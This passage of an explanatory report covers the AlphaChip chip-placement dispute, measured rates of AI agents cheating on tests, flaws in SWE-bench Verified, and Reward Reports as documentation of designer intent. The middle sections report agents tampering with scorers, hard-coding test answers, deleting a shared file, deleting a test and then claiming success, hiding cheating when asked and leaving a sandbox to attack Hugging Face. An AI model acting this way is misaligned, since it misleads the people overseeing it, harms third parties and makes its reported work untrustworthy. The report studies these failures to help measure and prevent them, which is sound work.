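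Google also cites its products as evidence. Goldie and colleagues list 10 of the agent's layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in a third, and 7 in a general-purpose processor. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) puts the number of TPU generations with the agent's layouts at four. Markov suggests that Google may have used the layouts in unimportant parts of the chip to support its research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the method. Production use is strong evidence that the layouts work, but it does not show that another method would have done worse.

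### What *Nature* decided

In September 2023, *Nature*'s editors added a note to the paper saying they were investigating concerns about its performance claims. Kahng had praised the work in a commentary in the same issue as the paper, according to Scimex's *Computers designing themselves*, and he later retracted the commentary. Goldie and colleagues say that the investigation included a second round of peer review and that an editor told them in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, the journal published an addendum by the paper's authors and removed the editors' note.

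Markov replied that the addendum left his main concerns unanswered. He had also accused the Google researchers of cherry-picking and misreporting, which they deny. *Nature*'s decision gives them some support, since the editors had heard the complaints and neither retracted the paper nor required a formal correction. But the editors did not replicate the experiments. Goldie and colleagues say a separate Google team reproduced the results before the code was released, but Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025.

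### What more disclosure could settle

On most of the public designs tested, Google's released agent did not beat well-tuned simulated annealing on the cost function both were minimising, and it used far more computation. The public evidence does not settle whether the original system beat engineers and commercial software on TPU blocks.

Fuller reporting in 2021 would have prevented much of the argument. The researchers could have described the starting layouts, published the code for their version of simulated annealing, shown how much results varied between runs, and given the size of each block. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the paper mentions "up to a few hundred" macros, whereas the addendum gives a maximum of 131 in the evaluation.

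Google had a legitimate reason to withhold the TPU blocks, since chip designs are trade secrets and few modern ones are public. It could still have tested its full internal system on public designs with many macros. Goldie and colleagues cite *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021), which reports results for an improved version on public benchmarks, but Markov objects that designs in that set have only a handful of macros. The San Diego team also fell short. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed designs behind the 2023 results and did not get them. The San Diego team has since published its data and code, and other researchers have repeated its simulated-annealing results.

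Even full disclosure would not settle which measure to use. Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that no single metric captures the quality of a layout. Designers of different chips will also trade power against speed differently. Researchers are still divided. The organisers of a 2026 contest, which naveenvenkat describes in *How team Archgen Ranked First*, ranked entries by average proxy cost. In *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement*, Gao et al. (2026) instead used feedback from the final chip metrics to improve their layouts, and report about 33% better total timing than the next-best method.

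## How often do current AI agents pass a test without doing the task?

Google's researchers trained their chip-placement agent on a proxy because fully evaluating each layout would have taken too long. Computer code is much quicker to check. Unit tests, which automatically compare a program's output with the right answer, often run in seconds, so developers can use them as both the training reward and the evaluation score. If the tests have a gap, training teaches the agent to exploit it, and the benchmark counts the result as a success.

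### From a weak test to a high score

Suppose an agent has to write a function that gives the number of days in any month of any year. It can see three tests: January 2023 should give 31, April 2023 should give 30, and February 2024 should give 29. A program that only stores those three answers passes the tests, but it can't answer for any other month. Programmers call this special-casing the tests.

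GRPO, the training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with its group's average, gives the same credit to a program that solves the problem and one that passes by storing the answers. Suppose passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. If an agent makes eight attempts, of which two solve the problem, two store the answers and four fail, the average reward is 0.5. All four passing programs are 0.5 above it, so training encourages storing the answers as much as solving the problem. If the problem is so hard that the only program to pass is one that stores the answers, that program's reward is 0.875 above the average, and training encourages only storing the answers.

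Suppose the trained agent takes a benchmark of 100 problems with visible tests. It solves 40 and hard-codes the answers to 20 more, so it scores 60%. Another team that repeats the evaluation will also get about 60%.

*Steering RL Training* shows that training can teach a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pass tests without doing the task. The model was rewarded for solving programming problems, but it could also get the reward by replacing the function that ran the tests. In every run, it learned to cheat this way without being prompted, after about 80 to 100 training steps, and it did so 79% of the time in evaluation.

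Models don't always learn to exploit a flawed test. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the models learned to exploit weak tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes. This may be because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries at least occasionally. A model is likely to find an obvious loophole during training but may never find an obscure one.

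Existing benchmarks have many loopholes. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a program that UC Berkeley researchers wrote to exploit the graders of eight agent benchmarks. It scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any of the tasks. This result shows how much cheating could raise a score, but not how often ordinary agents cheat.

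### Measured rates

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gave agents built on 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

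Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal, the definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This was a serious failure, but a study limited to agents fooling a grader might not count it.

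The low rates are imprecise. Gray Swan averages over scenarios, so an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The older Claude Opus 5's rate was 14.1%, well above that interval, so the newer model probably cheats less in these scenarios.

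TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. Its rate may also be higher outside tests if it cheats less when it recognises an evaluation. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of recognising evaluations in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

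METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had already reported widespread cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Agents got very high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. METR had tried the tasks on people and agents beforehand to make the tasks robust to cheating, but leading models of the time still cheated in more than 30% of runs in one set of AI-research tasks. Buntz notes that the rate was 100% on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

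METR believes these models understood the task, because they disavowed cheating when asked about it. Clearer instructions may not help much. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a test in which a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt told it to use only methods the designer likely intended.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, counting any action that was outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When asked about it afterwards, the models often did not disclose what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

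Cheating can also do harm outside the test. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark left the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that one agent found a flaw in the grader and that the trick spread to others within 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

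| Study | Tasks | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios of ordinary work | Fooling the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model |
| METR | AI research | Exploiting the scoring code or the set-up | Over 30% of runs |
| UK AISI | Cybersecurity | Attempting anything out of scope or prohibited | 7.8% and 12.6% of runs for two of the models |
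| Constantin, on DeepMind | Mathematical conjectures | Cheating despite an instruction not to | 14% of agents |
| Zhang | Real programming sessions | Seriously misrepresenting success | About 2% of sessions |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't show that agents cheat less on real work than in tests. Zhang's study counts false claims of success, so an agent that special-cased a test might not be counted. Many real sessions may also offer no opportunity to cheat, whereas Gray Swan designed its scenarios to measure cheating. UK AISI counts attempts that failed. DeepMind's figure is a share of agents that could learn from one another, so a single discovery can raise it sharply.

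For the same reasons, the drop from 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't measure OpenAI's progress. Comparing two models within one study, as with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, is much more reliable.

### Tests that only cheating can pass

Researchers can avoid most arguments about definitions by changing a test so that it contradicts the written task. In the calendar example, the written task would still be to give the correct number of days, but one test would require the answer 31 for February 2024. No program can follow the instructions and pass, so every pass violates the instructions. ImpossibleBench uses this method.

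An agent might still assume, as a human programmer sometimes would, that the tests are right and the description is out of date, so the instructions have to specify which takes priority. The resulting rate also applies only to impossible tasks, and agents may behave differently when a task can be solved honestly. Consistent with this, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated more often on harder versions.

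### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail an agent that did the task properly. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard benchmark for programming agents. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

For each problem, an agent receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems, of three kinds:

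- **Narrow tests (35.5%).** The tests demand a detail that the description doesn't mention. In one case, they import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%).** The tests check for extra work. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three together.
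- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved every other problem and failed all of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The remaining gap between the best agents and 100% may therefore have been a poor measure of their ability.

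OpenAI's other reason was contamination, because the problems come from public projects whose code many models are trained on. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled the name of a parameter that the tests required but the description left out.

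Narrow tests and contamination make each other worse. An agent that reasons its way to a correct fix fails if it can't guess the name the tests expect, while an agent that remembers the project's later history passes. Using that memory isn't necessarily cheating, but the resulting score overstates how well the agent would repair unfamiliar code. If developers used such tests as a reward, training would also discourage correct fixes.

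Running the benchmark more often would not have revealed these problems. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how much the score varies, but a flawed test can reject the same correct fix all ten times. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

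Even a sound test checks only part of what a programmer wants. Suppose an agent writes a correct calendar function for a project that already has one, copying 200 lines and ignoring the project's naming rules. The agent passes every test without cheating, but the project's maintainers would probably refuse to merge the change. METR found that many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged, as Latent Space's *FrontierCode* mentions.

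Cognition, a company that makes programming agents, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how grading worked in an early version. The agent received a project and one real problem to fix. Cognition then applied tests the agent hadn't seen, along with criteria written by maintainers, which covered whether the fix worked, whether it broke anything else, and whether it followed the project's style and conventions.

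Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison in Anthropic's November announcement of the model. Scores on SWE-bench Verified have exceeded 80%, but FrontierCode has harder tasks as well as a stricter standard, so the difference doesn't show how many passing changes are unacceptable. To measure that, maintainers would have to review changes that had already passed the tests on the same tasks. They should also review human changes without knowing who wrote them, because maintainers reject some of those too.

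A list of criteria is still a proxy for a maintainer's judgement. Maintainers disagree about style, and one project may forbid what another requires. Agents trained on the list may also learn to satisfy its wording rather than its intent.

### Better checks and their limits

Hidden tests can catch special-casing, because a program that stores three answers will fail when tested on a fourth month. But hidden tests can be narrow, as SWE-bench Verified showed, and they can't detect an agent that gets the right result by forbidden means. Failing them doesn't prove cheating either, because EleutherAI found that weak visible tests also let through genuine attempts with bugs. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems modified to make cheating possible, hidden tests added little to what a language model could detect by reviewing the agent's work.

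Closing loopholes helps as well. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. Agents completed as many tasks as before. Scale AI, another company that tests models, caught agents looking up benchmark answers online. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of those answers, lowered performance by about 15%. But developers can only close loopholes that somebody has found, and blocking a website may also remove information that an agent would legitimately use at work.

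Reading transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did, can reveal cheating that no test anticipated. UK AISI and NIST both used automated reviewers because there are too many transcripts for people to read. These reviewers make mistakes, which matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the reviewer catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of honest runs (invented figures). It flags 9 runs with cheating and about 20 without, so fewer than a third of the runs it flags involve cheating. NIST therefore had people confirm each case of successful cheating. This removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the reviewer missed, which is why UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

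Human reviewers can also miss flaws in a benchmark. Three experts independently checked every problem before OpenAI added it to SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but a later audit still found flaws. A strong model's repeated failures prompted that audit, which took at least 828 individual reviews.

A checklist can catch the simpler faults before anyone runs an agent. One for agent benchmarks might follow the example of Moumni and colleagues' list for their car-charging simulator. It would check that an agent that does nothing scores zero, that several different correct solutions all pass, and that the agent has no access to the answers or the grader. The Berkeley team has released a program, BenchJack, that scans benchmarks for exploitable weaknesses, though a clean scan doesn't prove that a more capable agent will find none.

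Since none of these checks is complete, researchers can report a cheating rate beside the score. Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated on 20 of those and tried to cheat on 30 of the tasks it failed. Its raw score is 60%, its score without the cheating is 56%, and its cheating rate, counting failed attempts, is 10%. Readers need the 56% to compare agents' abilities and the 10% to decide whether to leave the agent unattended. If the researchers also publish the transcripts, for example in the rollout cards that Masters and colleagues propose, readers can apply their own definition of cheating. Readers also need to know how the researchers searched for cheating, because a less careful search will produce a lower rate.

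## What should designers record about what they intended?

In the first version of *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (April 2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues observed that reinforcement-learning researchers were reconsidering how they report results, and whether numerical success matches what designers intended or would intuitively expect. They cited Mania and colleagues' paper on random search, in which some high-scoring Humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. They added that this rethinking serves scientific reproducibility, while their own proposal is for public accountability.

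"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" proposes that designers keep a Reward Report for any system that continues to learn or that its developers keep updating. In it, designers record what they want the system to do, which reward they chose to represent that aim, and which signs would show that the reward no longer matches it. They revise the report for as long as people use the system. The conference checklists, by contrast, mainly cover how researchers obtained a score.

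### Three kinds of feedback

A single description at launch is not enough, in Gilbert and colleagues' view, because a system in use changes the conditions it works in. They distinguish three kinds of feedback, which Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, explain with a thermostat:

- **Control feedback.** The system reacts to its current situation. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the room is cold.
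- **Behaviour feedback.** The system changes its own rule in the light of experience. A "smart" thermostat studies past temperatures and learns to heat more aggressively in winter.
- **Exogenous feedback.** The world around the system changes in response to it. The people in the house dress differently, and their other appliances may use more electricity.

Exogenous feedback is the hardest to predict and is usually not included in the reward. If a news site trains its recommendation system to get clicks, editors may start writing sensational headlines. The system then chooses from worse articles, although its reward function hasn't changed and clicks may even have risen. Gilbert and colleagues also mention Los Gatos, California, where navigation apps sent so many drivers along a supposed shortcut that the smaller roads jammed.

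A benchmark such as Hopper involves only control and behaviour feedback, because the simulator's rules stay the same whatever the robot does. Good results in a fixed simulator therefore can't show how people will respond to a system, so designers have to keep monitoring it after release.

### What goes into a report

The template has 26 questions in six parts.

| Part | What the designers record |
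|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the reward was in force, whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, performance metrics, oversight metrics and known failure modes |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, whose role the system takes over, how people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | The reward's terms and weights, the algorithm, the data, and coding details with a large effect |
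| Evaluation | Test results, and how far they apply to real use |
| System maintenance | The review schedule, update triggers and changelog |

Performance metrics are the quantities in the reward and any others the designers use to tune the system. Oversight metrics are quantities that matter but that neither the training program nor the designers optimize. The designers explain why each oversight metric is outside the reward and why somebody should monitor it.

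Training pushes performance metrics up whether or not the system is doing what its designers want. It does not push oversight metrics up, so they can reveal a problem. *What Broke & Why* applies the same reasoning to language models and recommends tracking quantities that the reward should not affect, such as the length of answers or the gap between a reward model's judgements and people's. However, an oversight metric stops being independent once designers adjust the reward to improve it. It then becomes a performance metric by Gilbert and colleagues' definition, and the designers need a new check.

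Under known failure modes, designers describe earlier cases of reward hacking in the same field and how their system avoids them. For example, a report on a boat-racing system would have to address the earlier case of the boat that circled in a lagoon. Update triggers are events that should prompt an early review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold or a complaint from a group with the right to demand an audit. The changelog lists each change to the system, with its date and reason. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between their proposal and other kinds of documentation.

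### A traffic controller

Their most detailed example is hypothetical. They imagine that Caltrans, California's transport department, uses a trained policy to prevent stop-and-go waves at a freeway junction in the Oakland area. In such a wave, traffic slows and speeds up again for no visible reason. The policy advises connected self-driving cars on lanes, acceleration and braking, and the human drivers around them adapt. The reward at each step is

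$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha\sum_i \max\big(h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0\big)$$

Here v(t) is the overall speed of the traffic and v_des is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. h_i is the gap in seconds between controlled car i and the vehicle ahead, h_max is 1 second, and α is 0.1. The first term rewards the policy for every step without a collision, because a collision ends the episode. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two controlled cars have gaps of 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, the reward is

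$$25 - 5 - 0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.2) = 19.93$$

The designers want to prevent traffic waves, but no term in the reward measures them, so speed and the gaps between cars serve as proxies. Publishing the formula also lets outsiders question the weights. Following another car by only half a second reduces the reward by 0.05 points, which the policy can recover by raising the overall speed by 0.05 metres per second. The designers may not have intended the penalty for tailgating to be so small.

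The oversight metrics include the number of vehicles leaving the stretch per hour, the number per metre of road, and the longest time any vehicle spends there. The last would reveal the failure in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, where one car waited on the ramp so that the others could go faster. The designers also plot every vehicle's position over time to show the waves. Average speed and episode length, which are also on the list, are weak checks because they nearly repeat terms of the reward.

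In the story, two observations show that something is wrong. First, the policy earns less reward on the real road than in simulation. A review finds that the 500-metre simulated road was too short for the waves to develop, and the designers extend it to 800 metres. Second, fewer diesel vehicles get through, although every performance metric stays within its threshold. Suppose that 200 diesel vehicles and 1,800 others passed each hour before the change, and 120 and 1,900 pass afterwards (invented numbers). The 40% fall in diesel vehicles is noticeable only if the two groups are counted separately, because the total rises from 2,000 to 2,020.

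### Three real systems

Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports on real systems, including MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that researchers have run since 1997. From 2003, new users had to rate at least 15 films before they got any recommendations, because the algorithm needed the data. Rating the films took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% of new users gave up. In 2014 the researchers replaced the requirement with a choice between groups of films. Measuring how accurately the site predicted ratings could not have revealed the problem, because people who leave provide no more ratings to predict.

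BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from its users, who could give each message a thumbs up or down. Users of the largest version approved of about 4% of messages and marked about 1% as off topic and another 1% as nonsensical, but they left most messages unmarked. Paid raters, who had to give feedback throughout their conversations, reported problems at a rate of 8.3%. The raters and users had different conversations, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they support the report's warning that the chatbot may have been much worse than user feedback indicated.

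The BlenderBot report also has informative gaps, even though Meta's designers helped with it. It omits how they measured the parts of the reward and which coding details mattered most. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the chatbot or what kind of incident would prompt a review.

The report on DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero and its predecessors reveals less of a gap between the metric and the designers' intentions, because winning at Go is both the metric and most of what they want. The report's oversight metrics concern the programs' influence on human players. For example, the professional Fan Hui credited his matches against AlphaGo with raising his world ranking from about 600 to 300 in three months.

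### Model cards and datasheets

Developers already had two well-known forms of documentation. A datasheet explains how a dataset was built and what it is for. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. A model card for the traffic policy might give the average speed it achieved in simulation. A Reward Report would add why the designers used speed as a proxy for smooth traffic, and what happened on the road.

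Developers usually complete cards and datasheets when they create the model or dataset. *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, Lambert's page for a Hugging Face online course, points out that nobody updates them when the model becomes part of a changing system. A card for each component may also explain little about the whole system. The chatbot BlenderBot combined several models, including classifiers used to decide which users' feedback to trust. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) argue that separate cards for these models would not have helped anyone understand the chatbot's failures.

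A team could issue a new model card with every update. Gilbert and colleagues argue that these cards would still omit why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected of it, and what evidence would change their minds. But a team could add those points to its cards, which would then serve much the same purpose as the reports Gilbert and colleagues propose.

Developers may not fill in the documentation, whatever its format. *RiskRAG* (2025) cites an analysis of 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, of which only 17% had a section on risks and limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the share was 39%. The questions in Reward Reports are harder to answer, so voluntary compliance would probably be no better.

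### Use since 2022, and evidence that it works

The organisers of a June 2022 workshop, *Building Accountable and Transparent RL*, hoped it would produce a rich set of example reports and a list of refinements. Hugging Face has since included the idea in its course, and papers including *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) have cited it. But it has had little visible effect on practice, and the project's own website, Reward Reports, lists no company or public agency that keeps such a report.

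There is also no good evidence that the reports catch failures. Gilbert and colleagues invented the failures in the traffic example. They reconstructed the MovieLens changelog from the site's history, and the MovieLens researchers had no Reward Report when they noticed the problem with new users. The BlenderBot report identified missing information, but as of January 2023 its changelog recorded no change to the chatbot. To test the reports properly, researchers might give several teams the same system with a hidden flaw in its reward, ask half the teams to keep a report, and compare how many in each group find the flaw.

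Another weakness is that the designers, or the organisation that runs the system, would normally write the report. In an earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), Gilbert, Dean and colleagues wanted third parties such as trade regulators, standards bodies and civil-society groups to be able to audit design choices and challenge them in court. An auditor who sees the report but not the code or the records of the system's behaviour can do little more than check whether the report is consistent.

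The traffic example would fail even that check. It gives an hour of simulation in steps of 0.2 seconds as 1,800 steps instead of 18,000. It also dates the discovery of the short road to version 0.3 in one passage and version 0.4 in the changelog. These errors are harmless in an illustration, but a real changelog is useful only if its dates are right.

Mehta and colleagues, who include the lead author of the original proposal, draw a lesson from environmental impact statements, which a 1970 United States law introduced for large projects. Agencies had to respond to every public comment, which opened their decisions to outsiders. But the statements also tended to become justifications for projects instead of a way to hold agencies to account. Mehta and colleagues see the same danger in AI documentation, and they criticise Reward Reports for not tracking key measurements continuously. They suggest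 collecting users' complaints, sorting them by standard measures and using the results in regular updates.

Automatic records would help with both problems, because a log is harder to embellish than an account written months later. *What Broke & Why* recommends storing each term of the reward separately for every rollout, along with the versions of the reward code and of the program that extracts the answer. When the reward is learned, it also includes the judging model's instructions and the thresholds for passing, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends giving these version numbers too. Somebody still has to write down what the designers wanted, because these logs only show what the reward was.

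### What companies publish and what governments require

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is the nearest thing to a public record of intent at a large AI company. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024 and a major revision in February 2025, which it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI separates its own aims from those it gives its models. For example, the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it wants its models to follow instructions within set limits rather than pursue that goal on their own initiative.

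In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert welcomed the first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec because it would help people tell whether an odd behaviour of ChatGPT was intended or a side effect. That is also one of the main purposes of a Reward Report. But the Model Spec describes desired behaviour and doesn't list training rewards, so a reader who uses it to recognise a failure still can't find out which reward produced it.

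Companies also publish system cards, which are long reports on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude 4 has a section on reward hacking that compares how often several models wrote code to fit the tests. The card names the general training methods but doesn't give the rewards. Researchers also need the rewards to understand why the rate rose or fell, but companies have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

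Governments could ask to see the rewards in confidence. Mehta and colleagues examined two official schemes in 2023 and found neither adequate. Canada's assessment of automated decisions relied on yes-or-no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" and covered little about how a system worked. China required companies to describe their algorithms in short written answers. The disclosed part of one filing, on the trending-topics list of the social network Weibo, was so general that an outsider could have guessed it.

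The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to the idea of a Reward Report. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. They must keep this documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it.

### Whose intention, and when?

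One objection to such records is that there may be no single intention to write down. The BlenderBot report lists three possible goals: keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, and doing both in a way Meta could sustain within safety limits. It adds that Meta might later reinterpret any of them. In the insulin experiment, a doctor might care most about medical risk and a patient about cost.

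*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (September 2026) recommends that researchers list every component of the reward, its scale and the people who helped to choose it. Where combining two outcomes would require a disputed trade-off, they should show the range of possible trade-offs instead of a single weighted return. For insulin, that would be a curve showing the lowest cost achievable at each level of medical risk. Doctor and patient could both see from the curve what the designers chose and what the alternatives were, though it wouldn't settle a disagreement between the two.

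Intentions also change, and designers may rewrite them to fit the result. A dated record makes this harder. Suppose the designers of a boat-racing agent write in January that it should finish the course, and in March it circles in a lagoon collecting points. They can't then claim that they only ever wanted points. They can still change the goal for the next version, but the changelog will show that they did so after seeing the result.

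A record of intentions works only if outsiders can verify its date, for instance because the designers filed a copy with a regulator or a public archive. The intention also has to be specific enough that a result could fall short of it. "Improve traffic flow" is too vague because it is compatible with almost any outcome. Kirouane and Petrocheilos were more specific in their Greek-language experiment, promising in advance to withdraw any claimed improvement that random rewards could match. Even careful designers will miss some possibilities, and few would think to specify that a walking humanoid should stay on its feet. When an unexpected result exposes an unstated assumption like this, they can add it to the record and note that it is new.

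For a simulated robot, most of the 26 questions are unnecessary, because the robot has no users and nobody needs to contest its decisions. A researcher working with Hopper could write four lines before training (the threshold is invented):

- **Intention:** the robot moves forward by hopping, with its foot leaving the ground.
- **Reward:** one point for staying upright, plus speed, minus the torque penalty.
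- **Check outside the reward:** the share of steps in which the foot is in the air.
- **Trigger:** if that share is below 10%, watch recordings before describing the result as hopping.

The robot that earns a return of 3,000 by shuffling would set off the trigger, so the researcher could no longer present its score as evidence that it had learned to hop.
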